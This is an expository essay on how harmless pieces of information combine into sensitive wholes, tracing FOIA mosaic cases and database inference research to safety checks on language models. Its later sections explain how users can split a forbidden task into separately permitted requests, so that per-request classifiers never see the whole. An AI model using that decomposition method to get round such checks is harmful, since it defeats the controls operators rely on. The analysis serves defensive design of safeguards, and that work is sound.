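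In a 1978 case, a requester sought the titles of study and decision memoranda that the National Security Council had issued since January 1969, and after a first refusal asked for only the unclassified titles. The council's staff secretary argued that the titles together would show a foreign analyst which issues worried the United States and how the government reacted to events. The court allowed the council to withhold the list, but left the requester free to seek an edited list in scrambled order. Quist notes in the later version that the order of the titles may have been a major factor in the decision. If so, the council could have scrambled the list to remove the sensitive relationship and still released many of the titles.

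In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), a case about bulletins of research abstracts, an appeals court partly considered the objection that an adversary can make the same compilation. It accepted that the Pentagon could classify such a compilation but sent the case back for findings of fact, including whether a significant number of the entries had also appeared in a catalogue available at public libraries. A large overlap would have weakened the claim that the bulletins revealed anything new. The Pentagon had replaced the bulletins by the time the district court took up the case again, and the court declined to order the release of the old ones.

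### From *Halkin* to *Sims*

In the mosaic cases, the government withheld individual facts even when no one had requested or assembled the whole, arguing that a foreign intelligence service might use them to complete a picture. *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a dispute over what a former CIA officer could publish, contains an early version of this reasoning. The court observed that an item that seems trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the subject.

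The argument's best-known image comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War sued officials of several intelligence agencies and three communications companies, alleging that the National Security Agency had intercepted their international messages without warrants. The claims concerned two of the agency's programmes, Minaret and Shamrock. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would harm national security. The district court dismissed the claims about Minaret but let those about Shamrock continue because much about that programme was already public.

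The appeals court held that the privilege covered both programmes. The public disclosures had not identified the people whose messages the agency had acquired, and even confirming whether it had intercepted a particular plaintiff's messages could be useful to foreign intelligence services. The court described intelligence work in the computer age as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger affair. Without the privileged evidence, the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had spied on them.

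Judges soon used reasoning similar to that in *Halkin* in freedom-of-information cases, though *Halkin* itself was not one. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), the same appeals court let the CIA withhold the names of private lawyers it had hired and the fees it had paid them. This time the court compared a piece of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle.

The Supreme Court considered the mosaic argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions involved in MKULTRA, a CIA programme of the 1950s and 1960s on controlling human behaviour. Some of its experimenters gave people drugs without their knowledge. The CIA relied on a 1947 statute that made its director responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods. An appeals court had read "source" to cover only people whose information the agency could not have obtained without promising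 confidentiality.

The Supreme Court rejected that limit and let the agency withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold the names of their institutions, because a knowledgeable observer might use them to identify the researchers. This is a small mosaic, and it is clear how the released fact could reveal the protected one. The justices also reasoned more generally that courts should defer to the director, because the director knows "the whole picture" and judges do not.

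*Sims* let agencies avoid the compilation rule. The Freedom of Information Act separately exempts information that another statute protects, and the CIA could use that exemption without showing that a set of items met the tests for classification. The mosaic argument could therefore support withholding a single fact even when nobody had classified the larger set of facts it might belong to.

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the government applied the mosaic argument to law enforcement. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), civil liberties groups sought the names of people detained during the investigation and details such as the dates and places of their arrests. The Justice Department argued that a complete list would help terrorist groups see how the investigation was progressing and which of their members had been caught. Two of the three appeals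 judges agreed, applying the exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could interfere with proceedings.

David Tatel, the third judge, thought the majority had accepted broad and poorly explained claims about the detainees as a group. Another, practical objection was that detainees and their lawyers could reveal the names themselves. The majority considered a complete official list more revealing than scattered disclosures, which is plausible because a government list confirms each name and lets a group work out which of its members are still free.

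Courts did not always accept the mosaic argument. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), an appeals court refused to let the government close a whole class of deportation hearings on mosaic grounds, partly because it saw no obvious limit to the argument. Another appeals court upheld the same closure policy later that year. Both cases concerned the public's constitutional right to attend hearings, so they did not settle how courts should treat the argument when someone requests records.

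### Pozen's criticism and the courts' limited view

David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, argued that the courts had become too willing to accept such claims. He agreed that harmless facts can become harmful in combination, and considered the theory essentially valid. But he objected that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could falsify, that conflicted with the act's text and purpose, and that invited abuse and excessive secrecy. He also found that agencies had asserted the theory more aggressively after the 2001 attacks.

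A mosaic claim is hard to disprove. An agency can say that a budget figure might help an adversary who already has certain other facts, but the requester doesn't know which facts the agency means or who might hold them. If the agency released similar figures in the past without apparent harm, it can reply that the adversary is still collecting information. An agency can reason this way about almost any document, because the argument depends on what other information might exist.

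The Freedom of Information Act, by contrast, favours disclosure. It requires an agency to justify withholding a record and to release any part that can reasonably be separated from the exempt parts. Under a mosaic claim, an item's apparent harmlessness no longer counts in favour of release. The subjects of the cases also give some reason for caution about such claims. *Halkin* concerned alleged surveillance without warrants, and *Sims* concerned experiments that embarrassed the CIA. The agencies may have had good security reasons for withholding the records in both cases, but they also had an interest in avoiding attention.

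Pozen wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely. The usual reply, which the Supreme Court adopted in *Sims*, is that judges are badly placed to do so. A judge sees the disputed record and the agency's explanation, but not everything the agency knows about a foreign intelligence service and what that service has already collected. An agency that set out the whole mosaic in open court would complete it for the adversary. An agency also cannot take back a record it released by mistake, though it can later release one it wrongly withheld.

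This reply is persuasive about the adversary's knowledge, which judges have little means of assessing, but less so as a reason for leaving the supposed whole undefined. Judges can read classified explanations in private, so an agency can tell them what picture it fears and how the requested item contributes to it without telling the public. In *Sims*, a court could follow the step from an institution to its researchers. Deference seems reasonable once an agency has explained such a step, and much less so if it merely asserts that one exists.

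Section 1.7(e) requires more of officials on this point, because they must be able to identify or describe the damage from the compiled information. They don't have to write this down when they classify the information, but under the Code of Federal Regulations they must be able to support the decision in writing if someone challenges it. A challenge may take a long time to resolve. ISOO reported in August 2026 that the panel that hears final classification appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because agencies had missed deadlines. That figure covers appeals of every kind and does not show how many concern compilations.

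### Applying the doctrine to a scope boundary

An organisation can adapt the three tests by replacing the classification standard with the list of products its scope boundary forbids. A reviewer of the supply assistant's four answers about the port would first ask whether they reveal a relationship when read together, such as when a certain ship will be beside certain equipment. The reviewer would then ask whether that relationship supplies part of a target package, and whether any single answer already reveals it. If one does, that answer was not permitted, and a per-request check should have blocked it.

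This test requires the organisation to name the prohibited whole, which avoids much of what Pozen criticised. The organisation can give the pieces to an experienced targeting officer and see whether the officer can assemble the prohibited file from them. If not, the claim that the pieces add up to it has failed, at least for that set. The Defense Department's caution about volume also applies here, because a supply officer may have a long history of questions simply from having a lot of work.

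Quist's remedy works when the forbidden product requires a piece that ordinary work doesn't, because the organisation can forbid that piece and allow the rest. It works badly for the port, where supply officers need all four answers.

The tests also fit information better than software. Section 1.7(e) concerns what a compilation reveals, but for a guidance program the organisation has to assess what the assembled product can do.

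The compilation rule applies to a set that somebody already has and can submit for a decision, so it doesn't help anyone notice that the pieces are being collected. In the freedom-of-information cases, the agencies didn't have to notice, because the requesters asked for the whole list at once. The district judge in *Taylor* imagined requesters who would divide the 168 units among themselves and ask separately. The Army said it would have caught them early, but nobody tested the claim. Its staff would at least have received all the requests and could have compared them, whereas a per-request check covers only one request at a time.

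## How separate answers add up

Someone who compared all the requests would still need to know which kinds of combination to look for. Answers can add up in four ways. In inference, a reader can deduce from them a fact that no single answer contains. In association, two facts are harmless until someone connects them. In quantity, a large collection of similar items is harmful even though each item is harmless alone. In assembly, working parts fit together into a working product. A target package comes mostly from inference, association and quantity, and weapon software comes mostly from assembly.

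Researchers in database security studied how facts combine long before language models existed. *Secure Databases* (1979) describes the problem with two sets: what a user knows, and what the user isn't permitted to know. Each query enlarges the first set, and security fails when the two overlap. Some of what the user knows may come from outside the database. Assembly doesn't fit this description well, because a person who builds a forbidden product may gain a new ability without learning any secret.

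### Lunt's distinction between inference and aggregation

The researchers worked mainly on multilevel databases, which hold records at several levels of classification and show users only what their clearance allows. *Views for Multilevel Database Security* (Denning, Akl and colleagues, 1987) listed inference and aggregation as separate problems for such databases. Teresa Lunt of the research institute SRI International, one of Denning's co-authors, returned to the subject in a 1989 paper, *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies*.

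A later survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center (*NCSC Technical Report*) uses the definition of aggregation from Lunt's paper. Under that definition, aggregation occurs when someone has explicitly decided that a collection needs a higher classification than the items in it. Inference requires no such decision and occurs whenever a user can deduce protected information from information they are allowed to see.

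Suppose an office notice lists Maria as the only person with a key to the archive, and the office calendar shows that she is away until Friday. A visitor who reads both can infer that the archive will stay shut until Friday, although nobody wrote that down. If the office declared the notice and the calendar confidential when kept together, that would be aggregation in Lunt's sense. Without the declaration there would be no aggregation, but the visitor could still make the inference.

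Lunt's term is narrower than the everyday sense of aggregation, which covers any combination of pieces. Ashby and colleagues describe inference as a vulnerability and aggregation rules as one control that organisations adopt against it. An organisation can review these rules because somebody wrote them, but it may never discover an inference that nobody thought of.

Inferences also vary in strength. SRI's researchers distinguished three kinds of inference channel, meaning a path from permitted to protected information. The archive example is a deductive channel, because the conclusion follows logically from the two facts. If the visitor had learned from the notice only that Maria keeps a key, they would have to assume that nobody else had one, and the channel would be abductive. If the visitor knew only that the archive was usually shut when Maria was away, the channel would be probabilistic,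 and the organisation would have to decide how likely a correct guess must be for the channel to count as a breach.

Missing information can support an inference too. Ashby and colleagues note that a user may draw conclusions from a record's absence or sudden disappearance. Similarly, if an assistant describes every pier in a port except one, the user has reason to wonder about that pier.

### Joining facts and collecting them

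In the usual example of association, a company lets its staff see a list of employees and a list of salaries, but not which salary belongs to whom. Similarly, an agency may disclose its own name and a contractor's name separately but keep their relationship secret. Denning and Lunt both proposed that the database designer put the relationship in a separate table with a higher classification. Ordinary users can then read both lists but can't match the entries.

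Hiding the link between two facts works only if users have no other way to match them. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in the National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, gives an invented example. An organisation called XYZ specialises in Russian, and the link between the two is confidential. The unclassified record gives the specialty only as "Language", but it also gives XYZ's real telephone number. An unclassified phone book connects that number to an employee, and an unclassified education table gives the employee's specialty. A reader who joins the three tables can infer that XYZ specialises in Russian.

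In the example, none of the three tables broke the classification rules. The telephone number was harmless by itself, but it connected the organisation's record to the others. The conclusion is less certain than the confidential record, since an employee who studied Russian may work on something else. Several such employees at the same number would make the conclusion much more likely.

Quantity concerns many items of the same kind. The traditional example, which Ashby and colleagues also take from Lunt, is an intelligence agency's telephone book. The agency classifies the book as a whole, although the individual entries are unclassified. Ashby and colleagues ask what the agency is trying to protect, which might be the total number of staff, the size of a particular office or the identity of certain employees. The answer affects how much of the book is safe to release, because a dozen entries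 might reveal the size of a small office but wouldn't reveal the total number of staff.

A list of faults in a communications network is a clearer example. A report that one circuit is down is of little use to an adversary, but a complete list may show that the network temporarily depends on a single remaining point. The list is sensitive because of what a reader can infer from it.

Lunt's summary of a 1991 workshop, which appears in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993), describes a quantity rule in Army guidance under which more than five records were secret but five or fewer weren't. Some participants felt that the information a reader could infer from the records needed protection, not the set of records itself. Ashby and colleagues report that some researchers considered quantity rules fundamentally unsound, a view close to Quist's.

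The practical difficulty is choosing how many answers to allow. Ashby and colleagues imagine a technology company that lets people see any employee's degree and subject but protects the full collection, because it might reveal which critical technologies the company works on. They ask whether the limit should be ten employees, ten per cent of them, or all the employees with blue eyes. Motro, Marks and Jajodia argued in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (1994) that it should be possible to specify which secrets in a database need protection from too much disclosure. The same approach would help with a language model. A limit of five port summaries per user is easy to set, but it is arbitrary unless someone can explain what a sixth would reveal.

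A larger number of answers can also let someone do more without inferring anything new. For example, a nuisance caller with one telephone number can bother one person, while a caller with the staff directory can bother the whole staff without deducing anything from it.

### A supply convoy measured in bits

For simple inferences, it's possible to calculate how much each answer contributes. Suppose a friendly supply convoy will travel between two depots next week, and the scope boundary forbids an assistant to disclose its movements. A user with no need to know the schedule is aware that the convoy could take any of 3 routes, on any of 7 days, and leave in any of 24 hours. This gives

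3 × 7 × 24 = 504 possibilities.

If all of them are equally likely, the user's uncertainty in bits is the base-2 logarithm of their number. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and removing one bit halves the number of possibilities. For the convoy,

log₂ 504 = 8.98 bits.

The user then asks three questions that don't mention the convoy. The first is about roadworks, which have closed two of the routes to heavy trucks. The second is about staffing at the receiving depot, which has an unloading crew only on Wednesday. The third is about the gate at the departure depot, which lets heavy vehicles out for only one hour that day.

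| Answer about | Possibilities left | Bits removed | Share of the original uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks (route) | 168 | 1.58 | 18% |
| Unloading crew (day) | 24 | 2.81 | 31% |
| Gate (hour) | 1 | 4.58 | 51% |

Suppose a per-request check blocks any answer that removes more than 5 bits, which means any answer that cuts the number of possibilities by a factor of more than 32. The three answers cut it by factors of 3, 7 and 24, so the check allows all of them. Together they cut it by a factor of 504, or 8.98 bits, which leaves only one possibility. (The rounded figures in the table add up to 8.97.) The first two answers remove 4.39 bits in total, so a 5-bit limit on the running total would have stopped the third. To apply that limit, the service would need a record of the first two answers.

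The amounts can be added together because route, day and hour are independent in this example. If the user already knew that Wednesday convoys always took the northern route, the answer about the unloading crew would reveal the route as well, and the answer about roadworks would add nothing. The number of bits an answer removes therefore depends on what the user knew beforehand.

Denning and Matthew Morgenstern, another of her co-authors, proposed a measure of this kind for databases, which Ashby and colleagues describe. It gives the share of the uncertainty about a protected fact *y* that disappears when someone learns *x*:

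INFER(*x* → *y*) = (H(*y*) − Hₓ(*y*)) / H(*y*)

Here H(*y*) is the uncertainty about *y* before the person learns *x*, and Hₓ(*y*) is the uncertainty afterwards. The measure is 0 if *x* gives no information about *y* and 1 if *x* fully determines *y*. The last column of the table gives this measure for the convoy as percentages.

Denning and Morgenstern pointed out two serious drawbacks of the measure. The uncertainty that remains after someone learns *x* is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to determine. It was easy for the convoy only because the example specified everything the user knew. The measure also leaves out the work needed to draw the inference. Trying every key would decrypt almost any encrypted message, so the measure gives a value of 1 even when nobody could finish the search in practice.

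Bits also don't measure how useful the information is. The gate's opening hour removes slightly more uncertainty than the route and day together, but someone who wanted to observe the convoy might well find the route and day more useful. Bits still suit inference in one important respect, because there is a definite fact to find and having some of the answers brings a user closer to it.

### Parts that fit together

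When the answers are parts to be assembled, the product works only if every necessary part works. In a small program that waters a greenhouse, one routine reads the soil moisture, another decides how long to water, and a third opens the valve. Someone with only two of these routines can't water the plants automatically. It would be wrong to describe them as having removed two-thirds of the uncertainty, because in assembly there may be no hidden fact to find.

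The amount of information in a piece of code doesn't show how much it contributes. A long routine may contribute little, while a one-character correction may make the program run. Whichever routine the gardener obtains last will appear to turn a useless collection into a working product, but it is no more important than the other two, because the product works only with all three.

Whether a product works also depends on the standard it has to meet. A hobbyist may accept a watering program that overwaters on cloudy days, while a commercial grower would not. The best software from Anthropic's simulated drone tests could pass an easy standard and fail a demanding one. An organisation has to set the standard before it can say which parts are necessary.

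With that standard fixed, let *f*(*S*) equal 1 if a set of pieces *S* is enough to produce the prohibited whole, and 0 if it isn't. A set *C* is a completion set if

*f*(*C*) = 1, and *f*(*C* without *p*) = 0 for every piece *p* in *C*.

A completion set doesn't have to be the set with the fewest pieces. The greenhouse could also run on a timer that opens the valve every morning, without measuring the soil. The product then has two completion sets:

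- the moisture reader, the rule for how long to water, and the valve routine
- the timer and the valve routine

The set of three still counts, because removing any one part would break the gardener's program. Withholding the moisture reader would leave the timer version available. Both versions need the valve routine, so withholding it would stop both, but it would also inconvenience anyone who wanted the routine for something else.

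The closest precedent in database research is T. Y. Lin's "simple aggregate", a set of data that is more sensitive than its elements although no smaller set within it is. Ashby and colleagues illustrate his work with four simple aggregates that overlap:

- A, B, C
- A, C, F
- D, F, Y, Z
- E, F, G, H

A user who can obtain neither A nor F can't complete any of the four sets. Protecting C and F would have the same effect, since C appears in the same two sets as A. Lin's method finds such combinations and leaves the data's owner to choose between them.

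Lin's method starts from sets that the owner has already identified as sensitive. With software, whether something is a completion set depends on what works, regardless of what anyone declares. If an engineer finds a new way to build the product, the organisation's list becomes incomplete. A list that covers every known design for the greenhouse program would still miss the timer if nobody had thought of using one.

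Such a list becomes impractical when the concern is quantity. Under the Army guidance discussed at the 1991 workshop, any six records together would have exceeded the limit. A user could choose 38,760 different sets of six from just 20 records. Counting the records is much easier than listing the sets, but it works only because the records are interchangeable, unlike the routines in the greenhouse program.

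Completion sets also depend on what the user already has. A programmer who has a valve routine needs only the timer, so the service may receive one request for a two-part product. A beginner may need both routines, instructions for wiring the valve and help with loading the program. Because the beginner has to ask for more pieces, they leave a longer record than an expert making the same product.

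### What a language model changes

A language model can provide pieces of information that the user would once have had to find elsewhere. Denning and many other researchers simplified the inference problem by assuming that the database contained both the clues and the conclusion. Ashby and colleagues warn that a real adversary would also use specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. Lipton and Wong (1984), in a report for Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, had already recognised that expert users could notice relationships in the data that others would miss, and that commonly known facts could help people infer confidential values.

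These researchers were concerned with knowledge that the user brought to the database. A language model has learned a great deal of general and specialist information from its training text, so a user can benefit from that knowledge without having it already. In the convoy example, the user might ask about a bridge without knowing which trucks are too heavy for it. If the model includes that information without being asked, its answer may remove more uncertainty than the supply records alone would. An administrator who checked only the records would underestimate what the user could learn.

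The added information may be wrong. When a user assembles a program from separate answers, they can often discover an error by running the program, and then ask for a correction. A mistaken inference about a convoy may look as convincing as a correct one until the convoy fails to arrive. Errors may therefore limit inference more than they limit software, at least when the software is easy to test.

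A model also reduces the skill and effort needed to combine pieces. At the 1991 workshop, Thomas Garvey of SRI described a method that assigns a cost to each assumption and each step in a chain of reasoning. He suggested that the protected information could count as sufficiently safe if the total was high enough. A total estimated for an unaided clerk would be too high for a clerk with a model that can carry out the steps in seconds. The records would contain the same information, with the same measure in bits, but the inference would be much easier.

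Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measure a related gain, which they call "misuse uplift". It is the difference between two success rates on the same harmful tasks:

uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate with the weak model alone

The strong model has safeguards, while the weak one answers harmful requests but is much less capable. If a user could complete 10% of the tasks with the weak model alone and 40% with help from the strong one, the uplift would be 30 percentage points, which is what the strong model adds to what the user could have done anyway. Brown and colleagues also cite a case of people using language models to seek remote jobs under false identities. Requests for a cover letter or an answer to an interview question are ordinary, but together the results supported a fraudulent application.

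Finally, the model can join the information itself. In the example of XYZ, a reader had to notice that the telephone number appeared in two tables, look up the employee and then find the education record. A user with a language model could supply all three tables and ask what the organisation does. Sometimes the model joins records without being asked to. In Anthropic's location tests, models searched family records to answer a question about where someone lived.

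A database designer can guard against association by putting a sensitive relationship in a protected table. This remedy is weaker against a language model, which may work out the relationship while answering if it has access to both lists and enough other clues. In that case, no stored table exists to be classified. However, when the model combines the information, its reply contains the result, and a check on that reply may detect it.

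## What a check on single requests can decide

When a user combines the answers privately, a per-request check only ever reads the pieces.

*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that an operator can use to check single requests. It labels a prompt or a model's reply as safe or unsafe, and can assign the text to one or more of 14 types of harm. Adding more types would describe the text in finer detail, but wouldn't provide any information about earlier text that the classifier didn't receive.

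In *TwinGate* (2026), a paper on attacks that split up a harmful task, the term for such a check is "stateless", because its verdict doesn't depend on earlier requests. This is why it cannot recognise aggregation:

1. Take a completion set whose pieces the check allows when each is a user's first request.
2. The verdict depends only on the request, so the check also allows each piece when the user already has the others.
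3. The user therefore receives every piece, in any order and over any period.
4. The user now has the completion set and can produce the prohibited whole.

The check may have judged every request correctly. In the convoy example, only someone who already knew the route and the day could use the answer about the gate to complete the schedule. To refuse that person and still answer everyone else, the check would have to judge the same question in two different ways.

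Some checks read the whole current session, so the argument applies to them only when the user requests the pieces in different sessions.

### Why memory matters

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) sets out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a system's steps and stops the system before a forbidden one. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each sequence of steps by itself, without comparing it with other sequences that might have occurred.
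- Once a sequence has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
- Every breach happens at some definite step.

Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three a safety property, which roughly states that some bad event never happens. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, though not all of them. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider corrected problems in the earlier account of what monitors can enforce in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*.

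The rule "No user ever completes the whole" meets the three conditions. The answers a user has received either contain a completion set or they don't. Later answers cannot take a piece away, and the breach occurs when the last piece arrives. A monitor that enforces the rule is also easy to describe. It keeps a list, *H*, of the pieces the user already has, and refuses a new piece *p* if *H* and *p* together contain a completion set. Schneider's basic monitor would then shut the system down, but he also considers monitors that report the problem and let the system take a different step. For a language model, that step could be a refusal, after which the user can still ask about other things.

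Rules about inference fit the theory less well. Whether an answer reveals a secret depends partly on what the answer would have been if the secret were different, and a monitor that observes only what happened can't make that comparison. Schneider therefore places rules about information flow outside the class that monitors can enforce exactly. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as never giving one user all three answers about the convoy.

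Schneider illustrates the need for memory with a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks messages only in the second. A monitor with a single state couldn't distinguish messages sent before a file was read from those sent after, so it could enforce the rule only by forbidding all messages or all file reading.

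Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, ranked monitors by how much of the past they record. "Memoryless" monitors, which have one state and enforce the smallest class of rules, rank lowest. Monitors that keep the full history in order rank highest. Fong studied monitors in between, which keep only an unordered set of the steps they have already allowed. This record is enough to enforce some well-known rules, including one that bars a consultant who has seen one company's files from opening a competitor's. It is also enough to prevent completion, because a completion set works in whatever order the pieces arrive.

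The monitor must also observe and recognise every step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the designer has to identify them all. With a language model, the monitor would have to recognise a piece of the capability in any wording. It would also have to link requests from the same person, and Sun and colleagues prove that protection is weaker when a service cannot do this. Researchers have built experimental monitors that read a model's history, but even a perfect one would need to link the requests.

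### Blocking one piece in every set

A check without memory can prevent completion if it always refuses at least one piece from every completion set. These refused pieces form a blocking set, which mathematicians call a hitting set or a transversal. Lin's method looks for such sets in databases. In Schneider's terms, the check enforces a stricter rule than necessary, so it also refuses legitimate requests. He notes that the extreme case is a rule that permits nothing.

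Suppose an assistant answers four kinds of question, A to D, and that a user can make a forbidden product from any of three completion sets: {A, B, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}. Each month the assistant receives 10,000 legitimate requests for A, 4,000 for B, 50 for C and 600 for D, or 14,650 in total. If *d*(*p*) is the legitimate demand for piece *p*, the organisation wants the blocking set *K* that has the lowest

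cost(*K*) = sum of *d*(*p*) over every piece *p* in *K*.

No single piece is enough. D appears in two of the completion sets, but blocking D alone would leave {A, B, C} available. Four pairs work:

| Pieces blocked | Legitimate requests refused each month | Share of the 14,650 |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 650 | 4.4% |
| B and D | 4,600 | 31.4% |
| A and D | 10,600 | 72.4% |
| A and B | 14,000 | 95.6% |

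Blocking C and D is the simplest choice because the check needs no history or information about the user. It works even if several people each get some of the pieces and later share them. If the check detects every request for C or D, nobody can complete the product from this assistant's answers.

Whether 4.4% is high depends partly on the denominator. If the assistant handles 500,000 legitimate requests a month on all subjects, 650 refusals are only 0.13% of them. But an overall false-block rate doesn't show that the refusals all fall on people whose work requires C or D, or that those people lose the answers completely.

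If a check has no memory and the organisation wants a guarantee, the check must refuse at least as many legitimate requests as the blocking set that refuses the fewest. Sun and colleagues give the reason in a more general setting. If the refused requests miss even one completion set, a single person may be able to collect all of it. They also studied a benchmark of programming tasks that models refuse when someone asks for the whole program. A blocking set chosen with complete knowledge of the requests refused 17.12% of the legitimate requests for the same functions. The researchers generated those requests for the benchmark, so the figure doesn't estimate the share that a real service would refuse.

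Keeping a record of earlier requests didn't automatically reduce refusals. Sun and colleagues also tested a monitor that had exact information about which function each request provided but kept one record for all users. It had to decide on each request as it arrived, and it refused 22.35%, more than the fixed blocking set did. Because the monitor treated all users as one person, it refused a function to one user when other users had already received the rest.

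### When the cheap pieces run out

The low price in the example depends on C and D being rare, on the list of completion sets being complete, and on users having no other source of the pieces. Changing these assumptions one at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the example | Cheapest blocking set | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | C and D | 650 of 14,650 (4.4%) |
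| Demand rises to 8,000 for C and 9,000 for D | B and D | 13,000 of 31,000 (41.9%) |
| Someone finds a design that uses A, B and a new piece, E, with a demand of 3,000 | C, D and E | 3,650 of 17,650 (20.7%) |
| Users can get C elsewhere | B and D | 4,600 of 14,650 (31.4%) |
| Users can get D elsewhere | A and B | 14,000 of 14,650 (95.6%) |

When every piece is common, as with the supply assistant's answers about the port, each blocking set refuses a large amount of ordinary work.

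A new design can make the check ineffective even though it still works as intended. The check still refuses C and D, but users can now make the product from A, B and E. Breaking C into more ordinary parts could have the same effect, and so could a better model that fills in a missing step. The organisation would have to review its blocking set when the model or the relevant technology changed, even if no one had edited the list of refused requests.

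Outside sources have the largest effect in the table. A user who already has C needs only A and B, so blocking C no longer helps. A user who already has D can finish with either A or B, so the check would have to refuse both. If users can get both A and D elsewhere, they can make the product without the assistant, and no blocking set will stop them. An assistant's check cannot stop a user from opening a textbook. Schneider describes a similar limit, where a monitor cannot enforce a rule that someone must receive a resource within a set number of seconds, because it cannot stop time.

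Blocking D may still be worthwhile when D is available elsewhere, because some users won't have the money or knowledge to get it. The organisation therefore has to decide which users it wants to stop before it can identify the completion sets.

### Reading intent from the wording

Even without memory of earlier requests, a better classifier could sometimes distinguish a planner's question about the weather from a supply officer's, because some users state their purpose openly, as several did in Anthropic's cases. Such a classifier will catch more of these requests, so an operator has good reason to want one.

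The reply fails if the two requests have the same wording, because the classifier then receives identical text and has no basis for a different verdict, however capable it is. A planner doesn't need to disguise anything for this to happen, since there may be only one natural way to ask for next week's weather.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the wording of requests reveals harmful intent in practice. They had a model divide forbidden programming tasks into separate requests, and generated legitimate requests for the same functions in other contexts. They measured how well various classifiers told the two groups apart, using the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen request from a forbidden task as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

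Two classifiers that judged only the current request could not distinguish attack requests from legitimate ones after the researchers corrected a flaw in the data. The legitimate requests all began with the same 162 characters, left over from the way the researchers had generated them, and the attack requests did not. Removing this opening lowered the score of a simple classifier based on words and groups of letters from 0.9999 to 0.489, and the score of Granite Guardian, a safety classifier, from 0.659 to 0.499.

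The word-based classifier scored 0.986 at separating requests for the functions from unrelated requests. It could detect what a request would provide, but not whether someone would combine the answer with others. When the researchers tuned Granite Guardian to refuse few legitimate requests, it blocked 0.498% of unrelated requests and none of the legitimate requests for the functions, and every simulated attack succeeded.

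Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their result, which comes from synthetic requests about software, doesn't establish how the classifiers would perform on real traffic. Real users may be careless and reveal more. The experiment does show that an attack request needn't contain any sign of its purpose, and that a classifier can score very high because of an accident in the test data.

A user may also have no harmful intent when making the request. For example, the officers whose separate answers end up in one briefing could each truthfully state an innocent purpose.

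A better classifier would still improve a blocking set by recognising C in unfamiliar wording and allowing harmless questions that only resemble C. It could not reduce the 650 refusals in the example, because the existing classifier already correctly identifies those as requests for C or D.

### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

An organisation can define a blocking set by listing forbidden tasks and allowing everything else, or by listing permitted tasks and refusing everything else. In the original example, forbidding C and D has the same effect as permitting only A and B.

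The two lists give different results when a request involves a task that nobody considered when writing them. If someone finds the design that uses E, the forbidden list allows E because nobody thought to add it, while the permitted list blocks E for the same reason. A permitted list can therefore stop designs that nobody has thought of, provided that each requires at least one task that isn't on the list.

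Omissions from a permitted list are also easier to notice than omissions from a forbidden list. An officer who can't get a legitimate answer will probably complain, and the organisation can add the task, but an officer who receives an answer that should have been forbidden may not notice anything wrong. This is a good reason to prefer a permitted list for a tool with a narrow job. A permitted list can't work for a public assistant that people use for everything from homework to tax returns, because no one could list all its legitimate uses in advance.

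A list of permitted requests, like a list of forbidden ones, doesn't take earlier requests into account. It prevents someone from completing the capability only if every set of answers that would complete it includes at least one the list doesn't permit. Limiting the supply assistant to "supply questions" wouldn't protect the port, because all four questions about it are supply questions.

The organisation also has to make the model keep to its list. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models could accept questions within an assigned domain and refuse those outside it. None of the models it evaluated, including the strongest, did this reliably. Two methods that changed only the prompts substantially improved refusals. Newer models may do better, but an instruction to answer only supply questions may not be enough. The organisation could put a separate classifier in front of the model, but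 the classifier would also make errors.

Stricter enforcement can also make a model refuse work that is on the list. *Steering to Say No* (2026) studied this trade-off in models that handle both images and text. Its method adjusts a model's internal activity so that the model refuses questions outside a chosen scope. On those questions, the method outperformed fine-tuning, a form of additional training, in 41 of 48 experimental settings. The paper compared these refusals with how often models wrongly refused questions within the scope, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on out-of-scope questions alone.

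If its check remembered each user's earlier answers, an organisation could avoid giving everyone the same list. Fong discusses a rule that sorts computer programs by what they do first. A program that opens a network connection counts as a browser and may not read the user's files afterwards. In the original example with pieces A to D, the largest lists that contain no completion set are {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {C, D}. A check without memory has to use one of these lists for everybody, and {A, B} serves the most requests. A check with memory could allow D to someone who had received neither A nor B, and refuse them A and B from then on.

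## Keeping a record of answers: lessons from databases

In the 1970s, designers of statistical databases needed a check that took earlier answers into account. A statistical database holds confidential records about individuals, such as salaries or diagnoses, but gives users only counts, totals and averages for groups. According to *Secure Databases*, the access controls of the time had "no notion of a history of information already given out". This was true even of newer controls that tracked where information had come from.

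### Two totals and a subtraction

Suppose a college lets people query its payroll but refuses any question about fewer than two employees. A user asks for the total salary of the five women on the payroll and gets $90,000. The user then asks for the total of the four women who aren't computer science professors and gets $75,000. The college permits both questions, but the difference, $15,000, is the salary of its only female computer science professor.

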